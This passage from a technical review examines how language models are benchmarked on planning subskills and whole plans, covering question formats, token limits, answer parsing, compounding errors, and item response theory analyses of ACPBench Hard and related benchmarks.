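Averaged over the seven tasks, GPT-4o scored 82% on yes-or-no questions, 75% on multiple-choice questions and 40% on open ones. Correcting for guessing lowers the first two scores to 64% and 67%, so the original gap between them is weak evidence that the model handles yes-or-no questions better. The 40% on open questions is still well below both corrected scores.

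The open models' accuracy falls furthest on applicability, from 82% on yes-or-no questions to 16% on open questions. It ends up lowest on action reachability, where it falls from 63% to 3%. A model that knew about a quarter of the yes-or-no answers and guessed the rest would also score about 63%. GPT-4o's 58% is not clearly better than guessing on a test of this size.

Open questions also have a different set of right answers, which accounts for part of the drop from 63% to 3%. In the original benchmark, the impossible actions include some from the wrong domain, such as driving in the ferry problem. An open question never requires the model to notice these, and the right answer may be "None" or a trip from a place to itself.

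Validation is the exception. The open models scored 49% on multiple-choice questions and 46% on open questions, and GPT-4o did slightly better on the open form. The multiple-choice options are always the same four verdicts, which give no hint about where a sequence fails, so the model has to trace the actions in either form. The open question is also easier in one respect, because the model can assume that the sequence contains an impossible action.

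The best question format for a test depends on what the model will have to do. An agent that picks from a menu of available actions faces something like a multiple-choice question, while one that writes its own commands must first work out which actions are possible, as in an open question.

### o1-preview's uneven gains

In 2024, Kokel and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 reasoning models improved clearly on multiple-choice questions but made no notable progress on yes-or-no questions. They observed that the models went through the options one at a time before choosing, which may explain why the options helped.

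Guessing rates explain part of the pattern. With two worked examples and a request to reason step by step, o1-preview scored 90% on yes-or-no questions and GPT-4o scored 82%. On multiple-choice questions they scored 87% and 75%. o1-preview's lead was 8 points on yes-or-no questions and 13 on multiple-choice, but after the correction for guessing the leads are nearly equal, at 15 and 17 points.

The prompt matters too. Without the examples and the request for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's yes-or-no score fell to 67%, while o1-preview still scored 87%. With this prompt, o1-preview's lead was larger on yes-or-no questions (20 points) than on multiple-choice ones (14 points). The original finding compared o1 with the best ordinary model on each task, and probably reflects how much examples and written reasoning helped the ordinary models on yes-or-no questions.

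Kokel and colleagues also limited the ordinary models to 1,024 tokens per answer but set no limit for o1-preview, which used 5,705 tokens on average for multiple-choice questions. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven.

### Answers that stop too early

Kokel and colleagues capped responses on ACPBench Hard at 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for the two GPT OSS models. These caps are most likely to hurt reasoning models, which can run out of tokens before they give an answer.

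A token limit can greatly lower a model's score on mathematics problems. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a small Qwen model scored 62% with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. A limit of 2,048 cut off 93% of its answers, and its score was 32%. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that a limit of 1,024 tokens lowered the accuracy of Phi-4-reasoning from 72% to 53%, while the accuracy of models without long reasoning stayed fairly stable.

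The published settings for ACPBench Hard also end an answer at its first blank line. This would cut off everything after the first paragraph of a model's reasoning, or everything after the first action if the model puts blank lines between the actions in a list.

These conditions probably affected some models much more than others:

- **DeepSeek R1** has the most doubtful scores. This reasoning model did worse than DeepSeek V3, the ordinary model it was built on, on six of the eight tasks. On applicability it scored 5% and V3 scored 21%.
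- **GPT OSS 120B** scored 0% on applicability and 5% on justification, where the answer is a list or a whole plan, but 78% on the next-action task and 70% on validation, where the answer is one action or one number. Kokel and colleagues say that the higher limit did not improve performance, so the blank-line rule or the layout of the answers may be a better explanation than the token limit.
- **o1-preview** probably escaped the limit. It had needed thousands of tokens for multiple-choice questions, so a cap that included its hidden reasoning would have cut off most of its answers. Yet it had the best score of all models on four of the eight tasks.
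- **Ordinary models** have less to lose, except in Alfworld, with its long lists of possible actions.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training and testing models, recommends counting how often answers hit the limit before trusting a score. That count would show how much of DeepSeek R1's result is due to the limit.

Huang and colleagues avoided most of these problems by allowing 8,192 to 32,768 tokens, depending on the model, and then giving each model a separate turn for its final answer. Qwen3.5-27B still scored only 39% on applicability and 7% on action reachability. The token caps therefore can't be the main reason for the low scores on these two tasks, though they make the original ranking of models unreliable.

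### How the program reads an answer

Kokel and colleagues wrote a program that skips any text that doesn't fit the expected format and evaluates only the first answer it finds in each response. If a model responds to a next-action question with "(board c0 l0) is impossible, so the answer is (sail l0 l1)", the program could take the rejected action as the answer. It could also mark a response correct when the model gives the right action first and then switches to a wrong one.

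The risk of misreading an answer is greatest in validation, where the expected answer is a number. A response that begins "Step 1" could count as the answer 1. This may partly explain why so many of the smaller models' answers were 1, although Kokel and colleagues report that formatting errors were rare overall.

All-or-nothing scoring lowers scores on open questions further, especially when the answer is a long list. A list of 66 actions with one missing gets the same score as an empty list. This scoring suits progression tasks better than applicability tasks.

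### Examples and wording in the prompt

ACPBench Hard gives every model the same two worked examples in each prompt, one from Grid and one from Logistics. The examples show the answer format, but the prompt does not ask for step-by-step reasoning, unlike the main tests in the original ACPBench. Kokel and colleagues justify this with earlier results in which examples helped and asking for reasoning added little.

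Their data suggest that the effect varies a lot. On the yes-or-no reachability questions, Llama 3.1 405B scored 59% with examples and step-by-step reasoning and 85% with neither. On the yes-or-no progression questions, GPT-4o scored 95% with both and 72% with neither. Prompts can therefore shift a score by more than 20 points either way, and one fixed prompt will suit some models better than others.

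How the problem is described has a smaller effect. Adding the PDDL files to the plain-language description raised DeepSeek V3's average only from 39% to 47%. The largest gain was on the next-action task, from 47% to 60%. Even with both descriptions, the model listed the possible actions correctly in only 32% of cases.

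## Do the separate skills add up to planning?

Scores on the atomic tasks can help in judging planning only if they are related to the ability to plan. Kokel and colleagues tested this in the original ACPBench by training a small model on those tasks and checking whether it then wrote better plans.

### Training a model on the parts

They took Granite-code 8B, an open IBM model, and trained it further on questions from eight of the 13 domains. In those domains, its yes-or-no score rose from 51% to 96% and its multiple-choice score from 20% to 93%. In the five domains it had not seen, the scores rose from 45% to 81% and from 17% to 71%. Before this training, its multiple-choice scores were below the 25% that guessing would give, so it probably often failed to produce a usable answer. Some of the gain probably comes from learning to answer in the right form.

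Both versions of the model then wrote whole plans for PlanBench problems, as did the much larger Llama 3 70B:

| Domain | Problems | Granite before training | Granite after training | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 600 | 24 | 44 | 57 |
| Logistics | 285 | 14 | 15 | 14 |

Kokel and colleagues don't say whether these figures are counts or percentages, but they are almost certainly counts. The paper gives its percentages to two decimal places, and here it lists the number of problems beside each domain. Also, if 44 were a percentage, an 8-billion-parameter model would have beaten GPT-4, which solved 34% of PlanBench's Blocksworld problems. If the figures are counts, Granite went from 4.0% to 7.3% in Blocksworld and from 4.9% to 5.3% in Logistics.

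A gain of 20 problems in 600 would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, so the training probably helped a little in Blocksworld. The gain of one problem in Logistics could easily be chance.

Even the Blocksworld gain is weak evidence that atomic skills carry over to planning, because both PlanBench domains were among the eight training domains. The training questions on validation and justification also contained whole plans, so the model may simply have learned what a Blocksworld plan looks like. Training a second model on other material from the same domains would have helped to show whether the gain came from the atomic skills or from familiarity with the domains.

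The experiment is better evidence that a model can answer over 90% of atomic questions correctly and still rarely write a valid plan. Llama 3 70B scored lower on atomic questions than the trained Granite model (79% and 74% over all 13 domains, against about 90% and 85%) but solved more Blocksworld problems. Belcamino and colleagues instead trained a model about a fifth of Granite's size on whole plans, and it solved 90% of its new Blocksworld problems, although these were not the problems Granite was tested on.

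The choice of tasks may explain part of the gap. Granite was trained to judge actions, predict their effects and check sequences, but not to choose an action, because the next-action task did not exist yet. Kokel and colleagues trained only one model, on questions with answer options. Training on all eight open-ended tasks would be a fairer test.

### How small errors build up

A plan also leaves no room for mistakes. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ:

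| Accuracy per step | 6 steps | 78 steps | 200 steps | 1,729 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 46% | 13% | 3 in 100 million |
| 99.65% | 98% | 76% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 99.96% | 99.8% | 97% | 92% | 50% |

The last column is the length of the longest valid plan that GPT-5 wrote in Corrêa and colleagues' tests. By this formula, a model with atomic scores in the nineties should almost never write a valid plan that long.

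Some older results fit the formula. Hirsch and colleagues asked models from 2024 and earlier to describe the state after a sequence of actions. On average, their success rate was 80% lower after seven actions than after one. Independent errors would cause a drop of that size if the models tracked each action correctly about 76% of the time.

However, mistakes are often not independent. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of its problems and is 98% accurate per step on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, but it writes a valid 200-step plan 51% of the time, compared with 13% if its mistakes were independent. A model that reasons before answering can also find and correct mistakes before giving its final plan.

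The steps may not be separate decisions either. The 78-action ferry plan for 20 cars starts with one sail and one debark, followed by 19 rounds of sail, board, sail and debark. Once a model has found this pattern, it mainly has to name a new car in each round. At 99% accuracy per round, it would write the whole plan correctly 83% of the time, compared with 46% if each of the 78 actions had a separate 1% chance of error.

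Dependence can also make things worse, for instance if a model loses its place as a plan gets longer. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) reduced Sokoban to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box between them. The player only has to move in one direction the right number of times. They drew the corridors as text, in 20 lengths from 5 to 100 and four orientations, and gave DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT OSS 120B eight attempts at each.

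All three models did well on short corridors, got worse quickly from about 25 to 30 moves and failed almost completely on long ones. Monti and colleagues explain the decline with the formula above, treating the error at each step as a miscount of the corridor's squares. Models also got stuck repeating the same move or kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens. The formula doesn't explain why GPT-5-mini did unusually well at length 50, which the researchers suspect was due to memorisation.

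Monti and colleagues first described the decline as a sign of a fundamental limit on looking ahead. In the journal version, they attribute it to errors that build up because the model writes its answer in one pass and cannot recover from them. This more modest explanation fits the evidence better. The task involves no choices, so it mostly tests whether a model can count characters in a drawing. When Corrêa and colleagues set problems in PDDL, which names every object and place, the best models wrote valid plans many times longer.

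### Simulating a world and planning in it

If planning only required getting each step right, a model that could follow a long sequence of actions should also be able to write one. *LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) compares the two abilities in a grid world with doors, keys, balls and boxes. The prompt gives the position of every object and the effect of each of the six actions. In the Predict task, the model reads a sequence of actions and states the agent's final position and direction. In the Plan task, it writes a sequence that takes the agent to a given object.

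The table gives success rates on a single attempt. The last column is the plan length at which success falls to 50%.

| Model | Predict, 26 or more actions | Plan, 21–30 actions | Plan, 31 or more actions | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 93% | 60% | 36% | about 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 48% | 22% | about 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 45% | 13% | about 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 8% | 6% | about 9 |

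The formula for independent errors gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap simulation errors could explain. Opus 4.6's 77% implies at least 99% accuracy per action. Malek and colleagues use 37 actions as a representative length for the group with the longest plans. If planning required only simulation, Opus 4.6 should write a valid plan of that length about 69% of the time, but it succeeded 22% of the time.

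Malek and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the comparison. They used different levels of the game for the two tasks and left the models' extended reasoning at its default setting, so longer reasoning might narrow the gap. Predicting a path with no obstacles requires only arithmetic on the agent's position, whereas a planner must check every square against a list of up to 180 objects.

In their written reasoning, the two Claude models calculated how far away the target was and proposed an L-shaped route with one turn. Then they scanned the object list for anything in the way, shifted the route by a row or column if necessary, and chose the first clear one. When such a route exists, it is close to the shortest possible, but on crowded grids there often isn't one. This explains why the models succeeded less often as the grids grew, while their successful plans stayed nearly optimal. A program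 that searched with a limited budget would be expected to keep finding routes, but increasingly roundabout ones.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found something similar in other domains, where 83% of the successful plans that models wrote in advance were as short as possible, although about half or more of all plans failed. By contrast, the strongest models of late 2026 always reached the goal in Cheng and Ling's sliding puzzles but usually took extra moves.

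In a third LLM-BabyBench task, models list subgoals instead of actions. When a helper program could fill in missing subgoals, 76% to 89% of the lists led to success. When it had to follow the lists exactly, 36% to 72% did, and none did on missions that needed ten or more subgoals. The models mostly identified what the mission required but left out enabling steps, such as opening a door on the way.

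### A measure of failure to combine skills

Robotics researchers can measure more directly whether skills combine. In *ATOM-Bench*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained robot-control models on 15 simple tasks per robot, with 100 human demonstrations of each. Some tasks taught a movement, such as pouring or stacking, and others taught the models to follow a type of instruction, such as picking an object by colour or counting. They then tested the models on 12 new tasks per robot that combined several of these skills.

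For each combined task, they calculate an *atomic score* (AS), which is the model's average score on the skills involved when it performs them separately. They compare it with the model's score on the combined task (PSR), which gives credit for partial progress. The *compositional failure share* (CFS) is the part of the failure that weak separate skills don't explain:

CFS = max(0, AS − PSR) / (1 − PSR)

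The best model, Pi0.5, had an average atomic score of 83.3% on the single-arm robot but scored 30.4% on the combined tasks and completed 15.8% of them. Putting the two averages into the formula gives (83.3 − 30.4) / (100 − 30.4) = 76%. Wu and colleagues instead calculate the share for each task and then average the results, which gives 73.7%. The weakest model, SmolVLA, had a share of 28.3% because it hadn't learned the separate skills well.

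The measure probably exaggerates the failure to combine skills, because it compares the combined score with the average of the separate scores. Three independent skills that each succeed 83.3% of the time will all succeed only 58% of the time. Using 58% instead of the average would make Pi0.5's share about 39%. This correction is rough because the scores include partial credit, but it shows how much of the apparent failure could come from ordinary errors adding up across the skills.

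The same idea works for planning if the expected score already accounts for errors building up over the plan. For Opus 4.6 in the grid world, the expected score on the longest plans was 69% and the actual score was 22%, so the share is (69 − 22) / (100 − 22) = 60%. Simulation errors would then account for about 40% of the failures, and the other 60% would come from choosing the route or from differences between the two sets of levels.

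### One planning ability or two?

Huang and colleagues examined whether the eight atomic tasks in ACPBench Hard measure a single planning ability or several. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from a table of right and wrong answers.

The test-takers were open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families. Each model answered the 1,040 questions in three ways: directly, after step-by-step reasoning, and as an agent that kept notes in files. Each combination of model and method counted as a separate test-taker.

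In the simplest version of the theory, a test-taker has one ability, θ, and a question has one difficulty, *b*. The probability of a right answer is:

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. If ability is 2 units higher, it is 88%.

With two abilities, the theory needs a rule for combining them. In a *compensatory* model the abilities add up, so strength in one makes up for weakness in the other:

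P = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d)

In a *non-compensatory* model each ability has its own hurdle, and a right answer requires clearing both:

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

The difference is large for uneven test-takers. For a question with all difficulties at zero, the two models give these probabilities:

| θ₁ | θ₂ | Compensatory | Non-compensatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 53% |
| 3 | −1 | 88% | 26% |
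| 6 | −1 | 99% | 27% |

In the non-compensatory model, a test-taker with θ₂ = −1 can never get above 27% on this question, no matter how large θ₁ becomes.

Huang and colleagues fitted versions with one to four abilities to the answers of 27 test-takers (nine models, each using three methods). More abilities always allow a closer fit, so they used two criteria that penalise extra parameters. If *L* is the probability that the fitted model gives to the actual answers, *k* the number of parameters and *n* the sample size, then:

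AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Lower values are better. They also hid some of the answers and tested how well each version predicted them.

| Version | AIC | BIC | Hidden answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 21,245 | 21,460 | 84.7% |
| Two, compensatory | 23,033 | 23,462 | 84.7% |
| Two, non-compensatory | 20,978 | 21,408 | 86.1% |
| Four, non-compensatory | 24,773 | 25,632 | 86.3% |

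They chose the version with two non-compensatory abilities, which had the lowest AIC and BIC. Its lead on BIC depends on the sample size *n*, though. A version's BIC exceeds its AIC by k(ln n − 2), where k is its number of parameters, and the published figures fit only if *n* is 9, presumably the number of models. More usual choices would be the 27 test-takers or their 28,080 answers. For any *n* of 10 or more, the one-ability version has the lower BIC, and at 27 the difference is more than 1,100 points.

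Assuming two abilities still gives a better AIC and better predictions of the hidden answers, but the predictions improve by only 1.4 percentage points. The same test-takers and questions were also used to fit the abilities, so this test doesn't show how well the two abilities would predict a new model's results.

Huang and colleagues also didn't try a one-ability version in which some questions separate strong and weak models more sharply than others. That version might explain much of the same pattern, because scores on some tasks could rise faster than on others as models improve.

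### Operational reasoning and structural enumeration

They named each ability after the tasks that demand the most of it. *Operational reasoning* means judging which actions are possible and what they change, and it matters most for applicability, progression and validation. *Structural enumeration* means working out which states can be reached and what every plan must pass through, and it matters most for reachability, action reachability and landmarks. The next-action task uses both abilities but isn't especially demanding of either, and justification demands little of either.

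The result for applicability doesn't fit these names well. Applicability depends only on the current state, yet its structural difficulty (+1.06) is higher than that of reachability (+0.50) or landmarks (+0.64). Action reachability has by far the highest structural difficulty (+3.63), and both it and applicability require the model to find its answer among many candidate actions. The structural dimension may therefore partly measure how well a model finds answers when the question offers no options.

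Larger models and longer reasoning were associated with better operational reasoning but little or no gain in structural enumeration. In a regression across all tested systems, the coefficient for the logarithm of model size was +4.34 for operational reasoning and +0.07 for structural enumeration. Compared with answering directly, step-by-step reasoning had coefficients of +1.81 and −0.39 respectively, and the note-keeping agent had +1.97 and −1.19. Prompts that asked for reasoning about reachability and landmarks helped most of the Qwen models on the structural tasks but hurt all three Gemma models.

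Scores on structural tasks can differ even when structural ability is flat. Qwen3.5-27B answered 57% of the reachability questions correctly, while the open models averaged 29%. In a non-compensatory model, better operational reasoning can raise scores on structural tasks too, until structural ability becomes the limit.

Huang and colleagues also used linear probes to look for the missing ability inside the models. The probes did well on progression and reached 71% on reachability, but only about 58% on landmarks and action reachability, not far above chance. They think the models may largely lack the ability to answer such questions, so better prompts would help little. This evidence is suggestive at best, because linear probes can miss information that is not encoded linearly.

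Huang and colleagues tested the models on atomic tasks and never asked them for a whole plan. The conclusion that "both abilities are needed" therefore applies to answering an atomic question correctly, and may not extend to producing a valid plan.

### Handing the model the reachable states

To test their interpretation, Huang and colleagues added a list of the reachable facts or actions to the prompt, without giving the answer. They took the list from the program they had used to check the benchmark's answers. If structural enumeration is what holds a model back, the list should raise scores on the structural tasks and leave the others unchanged.

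The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B.

| Task | Step-by-step reasoning | With the full list |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 56.9% | 70.0% |
| Action reachability | 6.9% | 10.0% |
| Landmarks | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Applicability | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Progression | 76.2% | 74.6% |
| Validation | 93.1% | 94.6% |

The list clearly helped on reachability, where the model answered 17 more of the 130 questions correctly. Gemma-4-12B also improved there, from 46.9% to 66.2%. Other tests showed that the content of the list mattered. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, and a false list that supported a wrong answer lowered Qwen's score by 23 percentage points.

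Results on the other two structural tasks barely changed. This isn't surprising for landmarks, because a list of facts that can become true doesn't show which ones must. The action reachability result fits the theory less well. The model was given the reachable actions and only had to name an action that wasn't on the list, or answer "None", but it still failed 90% of the time. Something else must cause at least part of the difficulty, perhaps the wording or the need to recognise that sailing from l0 to l0 counts as an action.

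Two of Huang and colleagues' preregistered predictions also failed. They expected scores to rise steadily as the list became more complete, but a list of about half the reachable facts lowered the reachability score from 55% to 37%, probably because the model treated missing facts as unreachable. They also expected the list to help most on questions where the probe had found no trace of the right answer, but it did not.

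When the model wrote a program to do the enumeration, its reachability score fell to 35%, just as its validation score had fallen. The program's result was correct in 325 of 1,040 cases, and the model gave the right final answer in all 325.

### Giving a model a simulator

Another way to test whether a missing skill limits planning is to supply the skill from outside and see whether plans improve. SimPlan, the system by Hirsch and colleagues, does this in a search loop:

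1. Take the most promising partial plan found so far.
2. Ask the planning tool which actions are possible at its end and which state each leads to.
3. Have a small language model estimate how likely each action is to be a good step towards the goal.
4. Add the extended plans to the queue, leaving out any that return to a state already visited, and repeat.

In SimPlan, the language model's only job resembles the next-action task. The good results show that the separate skills can add up to planning when a program combines them and supplies the ones the model lacks, but not that a language model combines them the same way when it plans alone.

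Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues let their agents query a simulator for the current state and advised them to do so when unsure, but in 58% of the runs in which an agent took any action, it never requested the state. The experiment therefore can't show how much reliable knowledge of the state would help. Displaying the state after every action would test this better.

La Malfa and colleagues used a pipeline in which models write the problem in PDDL for a planner to solve. With this pipeline, GPT-5.4 scored 100% on three of the four PlanBench sets and more than 90% on the fourth, compared with 7% to 49% on its own. GPT-5-mini's score rose from 77% to 92%, while Gemini-3-flash scored about 97% either way. The planner does the whole search, so the gains don't show which skill the models were missing.

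External tools also need a correct description of the problem. Monti and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a planner, a validator and a correct PDDL file of Sokoban's rules, so the model only had to write the file describing each corridor. Accuracy improved modestly but still fell as the corridors got longer. The files were nearly always well formed, but many described a corridor of the wrong length.

### How can models write valid plans of hundreds of steps?

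The atomic scores are hard to reconcile with the results of Corrêa and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more competition problems than the best classical planners, and several of the models' plans had more than 200 steps. Yet no model has scored above 50% on listing the possible actions in ACPBench Hard, or above 15% on action reachability. Three explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true.

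**Newer models have the skills.** Huang and colleagues tested only open models, and the newest model in Kokel and colleagues' results was GPT OSS 120B, so neither group tested the models that write the longest plans. The PetriBench results favour this explanation because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 answered about 90% of the hard questions about whether a step could ever become possible. However, both models are newer than any that Corrêa and colleagues tested, and they needed their highest reasoning settings.

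The atomic tasks follow the steps of a classical planner, but a language model may take different steps. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro tends to put every block on the table first in Blocksworld. It can write such a plan by reading the unstacking order from the starting state and the building order from the goal, with little need to track the states in between. The L-shaped routes in the grid world are a similar shortcut. Neither method uses landmarks or reachability.

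This explanation fits the results by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the planner Scorpion Maidu comes from Spanner and Childsnack, where plans are repetitive. In Rovers, it solved only 16 problems to Maidu's 31. But it solved 25 Floortile problems to Maidu's 21, and in that domain one badly chosen move can trap a robot.

The tests understate the models' skills because tight limits on answer length, all-or-nothing scoring and unclear wording lower scores on the open questions. The clearest sign is that o1-preview scored 10% on the next-action task in Grippers, though it could write optimal plans in that domain. However, the models Huang and colleagues tested still scored low on applicability and action reachability when allowed longer answers, so the length limits can't fully explain those models' low scores.

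To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need whole plans and atomic answers from the same model on the same problems. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Atomic scores of a model that plans well | Where its plans fail |
|---|---|---|
| It has the skills | High on every task the plans depend on | In states where it also gets atomic questions wrong |
| It plans by other routes | Possibly low on reachability and landmarks | In domains with no simple strategy |
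| The tests understate it | Low at first, much higher with longer limits and clearer questions | No particular link to the original scores |

The experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could generate problems in newly invented domains, some with a simple general strategy and some without, and use a validator to find the first inapplicable action in each model's plans. In a separate conversation, they could then ask the model which actions are possible in the state where the plan failed and what the previous action changed. For comparison, they would ask the same questions about states at similar points in successful plans. With 200 states of each kind, a difference between 80% and 90% accuracy would be about 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance.
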